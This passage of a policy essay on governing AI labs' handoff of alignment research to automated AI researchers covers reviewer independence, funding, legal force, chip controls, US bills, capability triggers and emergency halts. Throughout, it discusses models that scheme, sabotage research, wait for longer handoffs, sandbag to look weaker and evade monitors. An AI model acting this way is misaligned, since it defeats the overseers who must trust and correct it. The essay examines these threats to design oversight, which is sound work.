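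A cooling-off period would discourage reviewers from favouring a future employer, but it would also discourage good people from applying unless the body paid them during it. If 20 reviewers were at work at any time, each earning $1 million a year and taking a paid year away from the labs after every two years of work, the body would be paying 30 salaries at once, or $30 million a year. Reviewers on ordinary official pay would have a strong reason to think about their next job, so the expense could be justified even though it sounds extravagant for an international organisation.

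Choosing panel members at random would stop a lab or government from picking a friendly panel. If 10 of 40 eligible experts were inclined to favour the lab, they would form a majority on a random panel of seven only about 5% of the time, whereas someone who could choose the panel could give them a majority every time. But if 20 of the 40 favoured the lab, the chance would rise to 50%, so the fairness of the draw depends on who is in the pool. The body should therefore recruit some people from outside AI, such as statisticians, fraud investigators and engineers who have judged safety cases in other industries. Each panel would still need several AI specialists, so the body might draw specialists and outsiders separately.

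Governments can also put pressure on experts. The IAEA's statute forbids staff to take instructions from anyone outside the agency, and its member states promise not to try to influence them. A review body should adopt the same rule, although it would struggle to detect a private phone call from a ministry. It could at least limit each panel to one or two members from the same country.

Publishing dissents would make pressure on reviewers less effective, because a majority could not keep an objection out of the report. When the British government led an international scientific report on advanced AI, Ireland's representative published a short dissent calling its tone too negative. For a handoff, each reviewer could write down a probability that the model was scheming before hearing the others' views. If six said 1% and one said 30%, readers should see both numbers and the reasons for them,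 because an average of about 5% would hide how much one reviewer disagreed.

### Who pays?

Charging a fee to each lab that asks for a review would be the simplest way to fund the body, but a compulsory levy would be safer. Before the 2008 financial crisis, issuers of risky securities paid credit-rating agencies for their ratings and could take their business elsewhere. A handoff reviewer that depended on fees would have a similar incentive to seem accommodating to labs. Governments could instead charge every frontier lab according to its computing power, whether or not it asked for a review, and pass the money to the body without giving the labs a say in how it was spent.

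Government funding can also leave a review body dependent on a few donors. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the members of the Executive Council would fund the regular budget, so at first either the United States or China could cripple the organisation by not paying. The UN's panel has a wider membership but still relies on a few donors. Tech Policy Press identifies them as three high-income governments and a private fund whose wealth comes from the technology sector, and considers this awkward for a panel that warns about the concentration of AI power. Even if the donors have never asked for anything, people who distrust the panel's conclusions can cite its funding as a reason. A review body could limit each country or company to a fifth of the budget and keep a year's spending in reserve, so that it could finish an unwelcome review after a donor withdrew.

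Labs can also capture reviewers without paying them. Reviewers may soften their criticism of a lab if they will need its cooperation later, and a lab that gives them free use of its best model is subsidizing their work. The body should buy its own computing power and use a different company's model to help read each lab's evidence. It should also rotate the staff who deal with each lab. The body would lose some expertise, because newcomers would have to learn how the lab works, but they would be less likely to regard its habits as normal.

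## Should the body's findings be advisory or binding?

A lab can ignore reviewers even if they are independent, well paid and right. Whether it can do so lawfully depends on how binding their findings are. The options range from a confidential letter to an international veto, with several steps in between. Nobody has drawn up such a scale for handoffs, so the one below is an inference from proposals for AI in general.

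| Legal force | What an unfavourable finding leads to | Who enforces it | How a lab or state could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private advice | The lab receives a confidential report | Nobody, except perhaps the lab's own board | Ignore the report |
| Published opinion | Anyone can read that the safety case was inadequate | Investors, customers and employees, if they care | Publish a rebuttal, or never ask for a review |
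| Duty to comply or explain | The lab waits, or publishes its reasons for going ahead | A national regulator, which can fine a lab that does neither | Give vague reasons |
| Conditions on chips or market access | The lab loses supplies or customers | Governments that control exports and imports | Stockpile chips, rent them abroad, or use the model only in-house |
| National licence that relies on the finding | The home regulator refuses permission | The regulator and the courts | Lobby the regulator, move the work abroad, or call the handoff something else |
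| Treaty veto | No member state may allow the handoff | Member states, and perhaps the UN Security Council | Refuse access, hide the work, or leave the treaty |

Advice can have more effect than its legal status suggests. Under OpenAI's June blueprint, American evaluators would be able to recommend changes but not block a model. thezvi expects that if such an evaluation came back "flashing red", the security agencies would act without specific authority and the major labs would cooperate. That is plausible when the danger is obvious. But reviewers of a handoff may well be unable to tell whether the model is scheming, and officials are unlikely to improvise an emergency response to an inconclusive report. An international body would also have no security agencies of its own.

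A duty to comply or explain suits inconclusive findings better. British listed companies already follow their corporate governance code on this basis. A lab that wanted to go ahead despite an unfavourable finding might have to publish its reasons 30 days beforehand, answer every objection, and name the director who approved the decision. Other governments would have time to react, and a named director would probably read the safety case more carefully. But the duty would achieve little if the lab explained, perhaps sincerely, that a rival was about to overtake it.

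### Standards or certificates?

The two labs that have said most about outside review differ on how binding it should be. OpenAI's September plan asks for shared standards without approvals, while Amodei, according to SiliconANGLE, has argued for rules closer to those of the US Federal Aviation Administration. An airline can't carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until the regulator has certified the design. If a serious fault appears, the regulator can ground the aircraft immediately and hear the manufacturer's objections afterwards. Under a similar rule, a lab would need a certificate before a handoff and would lose it if an important assumption in its safety case failed.

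Belfield compares approval of a large training run to the permission that regulators require for a rocket launch or a high-risk biological experiment. This comparison fits a handoff better than aircraft certification does, because a handoff, like a launch, is a single event under particular conditions, while a certificate for an aircraft design covers thousands of flights.

The case for voluntary standards is reasonable. Experts can revise them quickly, countries with very different legal systems can adopt them, and a bad test does less damage in a voluntary standard than in a law. But a lab under pressure can depart from a standard just when it matters. SiliconANGLE reports that analysts writing for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, wanted the G7 to accept the industry's help with standards only if governments made the resulting agreement enforceable.

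OpenAI may be moving towards certificates. The second of the two principles in its 30 November statement is that progress past each capability threshold should require "demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place". Stephen Downes, who writes about technology and education, called the principles a fancy way of saying there are no limits. His criticism is too harsh if a regulator enforces the second principle, but it is about right if each lab judges whether its own safeguards are sufficient.

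### What happens when inspectors find a breach?

The IAEA, often cited by people who want binding international rules, cannot punish anyone. Its inspectors report to the Board of Governors, which can refer a state to the UN Security Council if it believes the state is breaking its obligations. The Council can order sanctions, such as trade restrictions, travel bans and frozen assets, or turn to military action. Wasil and colleagues explain that each member state then has to apply the sanctions under its own law and report back to the UN.

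Iran comes closest to success among their cases. In 2002 an Iranian opposition group exposed a secret nuclear programme. IAEA inspectors found violations, the agency reported Iran to the Council, and sanctions followed. The sanctions led to negotiations, and in 2015 Iran accepted limits and extensive inspections in return for sanctions relief. The United States withdrew from the deal in 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions. Iran kept complying at first, according to the IAEA's reports, but complied less as the American sanctions tightened. In September 2026 the Board voted to report Iran to the Council again.

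It took 13 years to get from the exposure of Iran's secret nuclear sites to a deal, and the deal held for about three years. Uranium enrichment is slow enough that even a response this slow can be useful, but a handoff could produce several generations of AI before diplomats finished drafting the first resolution.

*Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) adds two cases from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. In 2021, the OPCW suspended some of Syria's privileges after finding that it had broken the convention. Tougher measures failed at the Security Council, where Syria's ally Russia has a veto. In 2024, the United States concluded that Russian forces had used chemical weapons against Ukrainian troops. Russia lost its seat on the OPCW's governing council and faced American sanctions, but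 the OPCW opened no official investigation into the alleged violations.

An American or Chinese lab would be even better protected than Syria was, because its own government could veto action by the Security Council. Referral to the Council, the strongest step available to the IAEA, would therefore be weakest against the labs most likely to attempt a handoff. It might work against a lab in a country that has no veto and no ally with one, but using it only against such labs would make the body look unfair.

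In a treaty between two powers, each side has a simpler penalty available, because it can stop cooperating. After Russia suspended its part in the New START nuclear treaty in 2023, the United States revoked the visas of Russian inspectors. Both governments said they would still respect the limits on warheads, but neither could inspect the other to check. Such retaliation cuts off the evidence that a treaty depends on. If China shut reviewers out of its labs and the United States did the same in return, the world would know less about the labs in both countries.

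Wasil concludes from these cases that international inspectors supply facts that many governments trust, but enforcement depends on whether powerful states still want it, and their interest comes and goes. He thinks an agreement on AI should aim to gain time for safety research rather than to stop advanced AI for ever. It follows that a finding about a handoff will bind an American lab only if the American government makes it binding, through trade controls or a domestic law.

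### Chips as leverage

Belfield would use the supply of advanced chips to pressure both companies and the countries that import the chips. Each national government would let a company gather a very large number of chips only if the company accepted oversight. His Secure Chips Agreement between countries would start with a unique identifier for each chip and a registry of owners. Later steps would add records of every transfer, random audits, and security features in the chips.

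*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) also proposes building limits into the hardware. Its "Compute Pause Button" could stop any training run above a set size, partly through chips that need a licence to keep working. The paper compares enforcement to taxation, in which employers withhold tax before paying wages and the authorities later pursue anyone who still owes money. Similarly, licensing would prevent most violations, and governments would fine data centres or seize chips when prevention failed. The paper concedes that the hardware mechanisms in particular are not all ready for use.

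Controls on chip supply would work slowly against a handoff, because the lab already has the chips it needs. Suppose a lab owns a million chips and adds 50,000 a month. Six months into an embargo, it would have a million instead of 1.3 million. That would hurt its next training run, but the automated researchers could keep working. Chips that stop working when their licences run out would solve this problem, but labs would first have to replace the chips they own now.

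The United States has great influence over the design and export of advanced chips, so the threat would be strongest against foreign labs and would bind American ones only when the US government chose to use it at home. China would have good reason to see the arrangement as export controls under another name. Smuggling is another problem. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in December 2026 members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the diversion of his company's chips to China through a firm called Megaspeed. Huang said he had been unaware of it.

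Restricting market access can work faster. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic briefly had to withdraw both models. The office of Rep. Lieu, a Democratic congressman who wants a law requiring a way to shut AI systems down, described this as an awkward use of an export law. It still worked, and the department didn't need a new statute. But a lab might accept a few months without foreign sales if it expected its automated researchers to produce something far more valuable.

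### How much blocking power is on offer in Washington?

A national licence would give a government power over work inside the lab. The bills now before Congress test how much of that power American politicians and companies would accept. The entries in the last column are inferences.

| Proposal | What the government could do | Would it cover a handoff inside a lab? |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (House discussion draft) | Set binding safety standards, put evaluators inside labs, and block models | Yes, because evaluators would test models before internal use |
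| MONITOR Act (Senate, 3 December) | Refuse approval for the release of an advanced model | Perhaps not, if the lab never released the model |
| FRONTIER Act (House, revised in November) | Block dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards | Possibly, through a new category of risk from recursive self-improvement |
| Senate negotiators' draft (September) | Impose a duty of care and block unsafe models | Unclear |
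| Anthropic's draft (leaked in October) | Ask a court to block a model's release or use | Only if the danger was imminent |
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act (House) | Track how far AI develops its own successors | It could help detect one but not stop it |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to regulating a handoff directly. Hashim and colleagues report that it would let CAISI limit how fast companies' AI capabilities grow and require set levels of "meaningful human oversight". They conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research and development. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs says in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that the act would also impose civil penalties for violations and let states pass stronger rules.

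Most of the act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed, although the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately. If Congress passed the act on the first day of the new session in January 2027, most of the measures would start in July 2028, four months after OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher.

Approval before release, as in the MONITOR Act, is a strong power, but it applies at the wrong point for this purpose because a company can hand alignment research to a model it hasn't released. In September, a coalition letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked the Senate for independent examination of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally". That would cover automated researchers used inside a company as well as chatbots released to the public.

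Anthropic's draft is more revealing because it suggests how much power a lab that publicly favours regulation would give the government over itself. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or the model evading its developer's controls.

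Anthropic's draft uses the same numbers as the July text of the FRONTIER Act (Office of Rep. Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). But that text defines a catastrophic risk as "foreseeable and material", while Anthropic's draft uses "imminent". The difference could decide a case about a handoff, because a scheming model might spend a year sabotaging research before anyone came to harm. A judge could accept that the danger was real and still find that it wasn't imminent.

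To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to sue and persuade that judge. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains that the court would decide every question without deferring to the department or to the independent evaluators. It would have to weigh the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm of letting the model go ahead. Evaluators could certify themselves, and the labs could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

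Anthropic called the draft "sensible policies", though after the leak it said it would revise the wording that overrode state laws. There is a case for a demanding court, because a government that can stop any lab can also punish one it dislikes. Anthropic had already been forced to withdraw two models that summer. Hashim sees the draft as a company's attempt to protect itself from a capricious executive, and he thinks its provisions on security and automated research are better than the FRONTIER Act's. But judges could guard against abuse by reviewing a block soon after the regulator imposes it, and a lab can recover from a few weeks' delay.

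The most important difference between the proposals may be who bears the burden of proof, which also mattered in the example of the board's vote. An inconclusive review would stop a handoff that needed approval, but not one that the government could block only by proving it dangerous. Since reviewers will often be unsure, the burden of proof could matter more than whether anyone calls the finding "binding".

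Licensing also depends on the issuer's capacity. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on OpenAI's June blueprint, points out that mandatory evaluation would have real force only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. It suggests that, with about five frontier labs, direct government evaluation could be faster and more independent than building a market of private assessors.

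The prospects for a strong law have improved. Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), though they would still need Republican votes to override a presidential veto. Many people in the industry also want at least some monitoring. The Office of Rep. Whitesides presents the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act as a response to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to support an international effort to pace automated AI development.

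All three of the main bills would give the US government the power to block a handoff. Congress could keep that power in US hands and still give an international finding some legal effect. It might forbid the Commerce Department from approving a handoff until the review body had published its conclusion, or require the department to respond in writing if it disagreed. The written-response requirement would probably be easier to pass. It would put the duty to comply or explain on a government instead of a lab, and other countries could adopt the same clause.

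### What legal force cannot do

Suppose a review body can stop a handoff. Labs make 1,000 requests, of which 50, or 5%, are unsafe. The reviewers catch 60% of the unsafe requests, so they block 30 and approve 20. They also wrongly block 20% of the 950 safe requests and approve the other 760. Of the 780 handoffs they approve, 20 are unsafe. That is about 2.6%, roughly half the rate without review.

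Whether 2.6% is low enough depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If refusing a request does one unit of harm, mostly through delay, and an unsafe handoff does 200, then approval makes sense only when the chance that the handoff is unsafe is below 1 in 200, or 0.5%. The risk for approved handoffs is about five times that limit. A lab shouldn't go ahead on the basis of a valid approval alone, and a law making approvals binding would not change that risk.

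Legal force does matter for refusals. The next table gives the total loss from all 1,000 requests, depending on how many unsafe requests the reviewers catch and how often labs obey their refusals. With no review, the total would be 10,000 units.

| | Labs obey half of the refusals | Labs obey every refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers catch 60% of unsafe requests | 7,110 | 4,220 |
| Reviewers catch 99% of unsafe requests | 5,170 | 340 |

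Making the weak review fully binding cuts the total loss by about 40%. Refusing all 1,000 requests would cut it much further, to 1,000 units, which is less than a quarter of the loss under the binding review. If the reviewers kept blocking a fifth of the safe requests, they would have to catch about 92% of the unsafe ones to do better than a blanket refusal. Good evidence also can't replace legal force, because if labs ignored half of the refusals, about 25 unsafe handoffs would go ahead even if reviewers caught 99% of unsafe requests.

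These figures are invented, and the result is sensitive to them. If an unsafe handoff did less than 39 times as much harm as a refusal, a 2.6% risk would be acceptable. That could happen if delay was very harmful, for instance because a reckless rival was close behind. If only 1% of requests were unsafe, the same mediocre reviewers would bring the risk down to about 0.5%. Nobody knows the true share of unsafe requests, and a detection rate measured on models with planted aims may overstate the reviewers' ability to catch them.

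The Biological Weapons Convention is a case of strong law with weak evidence. It bans a whole class of weapons and binds every member, but it has no formal process for inspections. The Soviet Union belonged to it and secretly developed biological weapons anyway. Wasil and colleagues note that the world learned of the programme from defectors. Al Ramiah and colleagues state as a general rule that companies and states ignore rules that are not enforced, and that they secretly get round enforcement if nobody verifies compliance.

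In the example, a blanket refusal does better than a weak review, which seems to favour a ban. A draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, published in conference proceedings in July 2026, takes that approach. It would prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence and research that makes the agreement harder to verify. The parties would check compliance with its limits on training by tracking chips and how they are used. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence and a new cabinet department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

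Inspectors have an easier task under a ban. They have to find out whether forbidden research took place, which is hard, but not whether a model is scheming, which may be impossible for now. However, research leaves fewer traces than a giant training run, particularly if it needs only small experiments. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but concedes that advances in AI could weaken it and that the political will does not yet exist. The example also treats a refusal as a single delay with a fixed loss. The loss from a ban that lasted for decades would be much larger, and would include whatever alignment research the AI systems might have done well.

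One compromise is to make the body's refusals binding but have its approvals only allow a lab to proceed to another check. The lab would remain liable for any harm, so it could not use the approval as a defence. The Institute for Security and Technology regards liability for severe harm as the backstop that would ensure a lab faced consequences for neglecting its other duties, though OpenAI's blueprint includes such liability only as a principle.

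The other check might be a supervised trial. If a trial caught 85% of the 20 unsafe handoffs that the reviewers had approved, and wrongly stopped 10% of the safe ones, 3 unsafe handoffs and 684 safe ones would remain. The risk would fall to about 0.4%, just under the limit. But if the trial missed the same problems as the review, it would catch none of the 20, and the risk would rise slightly, to 2.8%, because the trial would have stopped only safe handoffs.

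## Could review keep pace with research done at machine speed?

A review followed by a supervised trial would take months, and the lab's models would keep improving in the meantime. Kinniment and colleagues found that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. The time horizons of the best public models have risen from about an hour in March 2025 to 27 hours.

If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it would grow by a factor of about 1.8 during a three-month review. A lab whose model had a 27-hour horizon when it applied would have one with a 48-hour horizon by the time it got an answer. Three months is a realistic length for a review, since METR's staff spent a few months investigating how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic.

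Automated research could shorten the horizon's doubling time. If progress ran ten times faster, the horizon would double more than eight times in three months. It would grow about 320 times, from 27 hours to 8,700 hours, which is over four years of a person's full-time work. A body that wanted a new review at every doubling would have to complete one every 11 days, instead of every 110 days at the current pace.

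| Pace compared with today | Days per doubling | Growth during a three-month review |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 110 | 1.8 times |
| Twice as fast | 55 | 3.2 times |
| Three times as fast | 37 | 5.7 times |
| Ten times as fast | 11 | 320 times |

The tenfold figure is an assumption, and the nearest measurement is much lower. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3. METR thought AI's own contribution probably explained most of the increase, and saw no bottleneck that would stop it from growing. If the pace tripled from today's level, a one-month review would leave reviewers as far behind as a three-month review does now, and one month seems achievable. Keeping up with the pace in the bottom row would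 require a different method of review.

### What does a doubling measure?

A time horizon covers only part of what a model can do, and the same proportional increase may not always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

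The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied METR's assumptions about how long tasks take people, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But the horizons themselves could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, equivalent to more than four months of progress at the current rate.

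Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that real work is much messier than METR's tasks. He finds that, at an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured internally and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. If Naam is right, reviewers have more time than the table suggests. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* partly supports this, because the acceleration it finds is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers.

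However, a safety case can go out of date even if the horizon doesn't change, for instance if extra training makes a model better only at controlling its written reasoning. The horizon gives reviewers a rough guide to when a safety case is out of date, but they need other measures too.

### Reviewers who are already there

Reviewers spend much of a review learning how the lab works and negotiating access. Embedded auditors would have done both before the request arrived, and they could keep the safety case current and read only what had changed. If four-fifths of the evidence carried over from the previous case, a 90-day review would take 18 days. That is fast enough if progress is three times as fast as today, but not if it is ten times as fast.

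Continuous review would probably fail because there would be too much work to review. The AI's output grows with the lab's computing power, while the auditors' capacity grows with hiring. A team that examined one experiment in ten in January might examine one in a hundred by December without anyone having decided to lower the standard. The body should publish the fraction it examines every month, along with the age of the oldest change that no auditor has looked at, because a growing backlog would mean that review is no longer continuous.

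### Small handoffs before large ones

A lab could start with work that people can redo. It might let the model run one line of research for a week while a human team works on the same problem, and keep the results out of its next model's training until someone has checked them. If reviewers found nothing wrong, the next handoff could last two weeks, then four, and so on. An honest mistake would do limited damage, and reviewers would get a record of earlier handoffs, which they now lack.

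Handoffs of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 weeks add up to 31 weeks. In that time, at today's pace, the horizon would grow about fourfold. The lab would want to use a newer model well before the last handoff, and reviewers would have to decide how much of the old model's record applied to the new one.

Good behaviour during small handoffs is also weak evidence against scheming, because a scheming model could wait for a longer one. A handoff can also stop being reversible without anyone noticing, for example once the lab has trained a successor on the results. To check for this, reviewers could time the human team whenever it practises taking the work back. If that took two days after the first handoff and three weeks after the fourth, the body should not approve a fifth.

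### Approvals that lapse

The body could approve a model for a range of capability instead of a fixed period. It might let a lab use the model and its minor updates for alignment research as long as the model's time horizon stayed below 60 hours and it evaded a standard monitor in fewer than 5% of attempts. Permission would end automatically when the model reached either limit, so nobody would have to argue for withdrawing it.

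A fixed expiry date would be simpler, but choosing one requires forecasting progress, and good forecasters have recently been wrong. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by only 15% to 30% this year, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

Measurement is the weak point because estimates of a model's time horizon can be imprecise and late. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the current rate of progress, horizons would take about 13 months to grow from the low end of that interval to the high end. If an approval had covered the model only up to a 24-hour horizon, nobody could have said whether it still applied. METR also warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that, because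 of its limited capacity, it may take some time to measure a new model or may skip it.

Harder tests would narrow the interval, but they would be expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over $1 million. If progress ran ten times faster, money would not be enough, because timing one person on an 8,700-hour task would take more than four years of full-time work.

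The body could count this uncertainty against the lab by letting an approval lapse when the upper end of the estimate passes the limit, or when the latest measurement is more than a month old. The lab would then want to pay for better tests, though it would also gain from making its model look weaker than it is. Auditors should be suspicious of a model that scores just below the limit and then does far more in the lab's own research.

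### What could a trigger measure?

Reviewers may want to act before an approval lapses. The body and the lab could agree in advance that certain results would lead to more auditors, a new review or notice to other governments. Because the response would already be settled, the lab could not spend a month debating what to do.

Anthropic's safety policy already has a threshold called "dramatic acceleration". Cotra, quoted by Mowshowitz, thinks METR's findings show that the company has probably crossed it. People can disagree in good faith about whether a term like this applies, and outsiders can't see most of the evidence needed to settle this case. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of what METR saw had several plausible interpretations.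 A useful trigger therefore needs a numerical threshold, and someone outside the lab who can see the data and declare that the lab has reached it.

Training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, is a poor proxy for capability, though it would be the most convenient one because inspectors can estimate it from chips and electricity. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discloses that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Outsiders had typically guessed too high. A trigger set at 10^26 operations would have missed those models. Better algorithms explain most of the recent gains, and automated researchers would work on finding more of them, so the proxy would get worse as a handoff became more likely. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps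 the most important resource for AI research, so auditors should track how labs use it, but they should not treat the size of a training run as a measure of the model's capability.

In November, Pachocki suggested limits on a different number, pretraining loss. Labs would commit to common limits on this and other measures, and cross each limit only when their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a stated milestone. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how well it predicts text it has not seen. If the model gives the correct next fragment a probability of 50%, its loss on that fragment is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. At 90%, the loss is 0.11.

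Loss has an advantage over compute as a measure because it reflects better algorithms as well as bigger training runs. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

But loss misses whatever a model learns afterwards. Kaplan compared it with a capability score that combines many tests. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost identical losses, between 0.902 and 0.904, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. A rule that blocked models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports little difference in loss even between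 GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three years apart. A trigger based on loss could have missed most of the progress in between.

Labs could also cheat by making a model look weaker than it is. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that an extremely capable model could give the letter Z a probability of zero, which would make its loss infinite on any text containing a Z. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one, so they would have to read the training code and data. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents.

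Kaplan would track loss, capability after all training, the ability to evade monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) similarly argues that AI's share of development work and people's ability to monitor AI deserve at least as much attention as performance. Anthropic has also begun to measure how well people oversee its agents, which is closer to the definition of a handoff than any of the other measures. The triggers in the table are invented examples.

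| Measure | Possible trigger | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Capability score after training | A rise of five points since the approval | The model may hide abilities, and tests wear out |
| Evading monitors | More than 5% of attempts go unnoticed | The result depends on the monitor and on how hard the model tries |
| Speed-up of AI research | Progress at twice its earlier rate | METR's range of 1.3 to 3 would include the trigger |
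| Human oversight of research | People seriously review fewer than one experiment in five | Reviewers may sign without reading |

The row on human oversight is the most relevant to a handoff, and auditors could check it by asking reviewers to explain experiments they had signed off on. For the speed-up measure, the founding agreement would have to say what happens when the estimate is too uncertain to show whether a lab has reached the trigger. The cautious rule is to apply the trigger unless the lab can show it is below the threshold. If the way a lab works changes completely and no measure reaches its trigger, the body has chosen the wrong measures.

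### Letting AI help the reviewers

If AI produces research faster than people can read it, reviewers will need AI to read it for them. METR and Redwood Research have already used AI agents to read the Hugging Face transcripts, but the agents were often unreliable.

METR's November tests suggest where such help is weakest. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Both tasks are close to a reviewer's job, which includes designing tests the lab has not prepared for and deciding whether an argument holds up. Models may well improve at both, but a body that opened next year would be working with models about as capable as today's.

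AI assistance is much easier to trust when a person can check the answer. If an assistant reports that a particular experiment used the wrong dataset, a reviewer can open the file and look, but if it reports that 10,000 experiments contain no sabotage, the reviewer can only repeat the search or trust it. The body could therefore use AI freely to raise objections, while giving a report that finds no problems no more weight than the assistant's record of catching deliberately planted faults justifies.

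This arrangement makes people the bottleneck. If people must do a tenth of a 90-day review themselves, the review still takes nine days even if AI does the rest instantly. At ten times today's pace, that would leave two days before the next doubling. Hiring more people would speed up checks of individual objections, but it would do little to speed up the final judgement, which a panel has to discuss together.

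Choosing an AI to help with the review is also difficult, because the body would be relying on the kind of system it is judging. The lab's newest model may be the only one that can follow the work, but it would be helping to assess itself, which is a problem if it is scheming. Using a rival lab's model introduces a commercial interest, and that model may still share blind spots with the one under review. An older model, which people have studied for longer, is less likely to be scheming successfully but may miss what a stronger one has hidden. Labs also keep internal models that are more capable than anything they sell, so outsiders will usually use a weaker AI to check a stronger one.

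The best compromise may be to let every available model look for problems, since a false alarm only wastes time, and to have the older, better-understood model decide which files people never see. Deciding what people never see is dangerous because an assistant that sorts 10,000 experiments into 200 to read and 9,800 to skip has made most of the review's decisions. People should read a random sample of the 9,800.

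The reviewers may also gradually stop disagreeing with their AI assistant. If a panel overruled it on 15% of points in the first review and 1% in the fifth, the assistant might have improved, or the reviewers might have stopped thinking critically about its conclusions. The body could test for this by inserting a few false conclusions into the assistant's reports. If reviewers accepted them, the body would have handed its own judgment to AI without anyone reviewing that decision.

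### Stopping quickly

Some problems will need action before any kind of review could finish. Chan and colleagues want governments to monitor high-stakes AI research experiments and build the option to shut them down. For a handoff, a national regulator could authorise the body's on-site staff to halt the AI's research for 72 hours on evidence well short of proof, such as missing logs or a model whose fingerprint did not match the approved one. Only the regulator could renew the halt. The short limit would reduce the harm from a mistaken or politically motivated halt, and might make staff more willing to use the power.

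If research progressed ten times faster, a three-day delay in finding the right official would allow as much progress as a month does now. The research cluster should therefore automatically stop accepting new jobs when the logs stop arriving, and people should decide whether to restart it.

The most likely failure is that nobody dares to order a halt. A halt would cost the lab a great deal of money, and the person who ordered it would look foolish if nothing was wrong. If the AI doing the research also runs the lab's security or monitors its other agents, switching it off might even be more dangerous than leaving it on. The body could require the lab, as a condition of approval, to keep those jobs on separate systems, and could hold regular drills so that a halt becomes routine. It should worry if the drills get slower, or if events on the agreed list keep occurring without anyone ordering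 a halt.

### Slowing the research down

The remedies so far aim to speed up review or limit what happens during it. A speed limit would instead slow what is being reviewed. If the limit stretched the doubling time to nine months, the horizon would grow by only about 26% during a three-month review.

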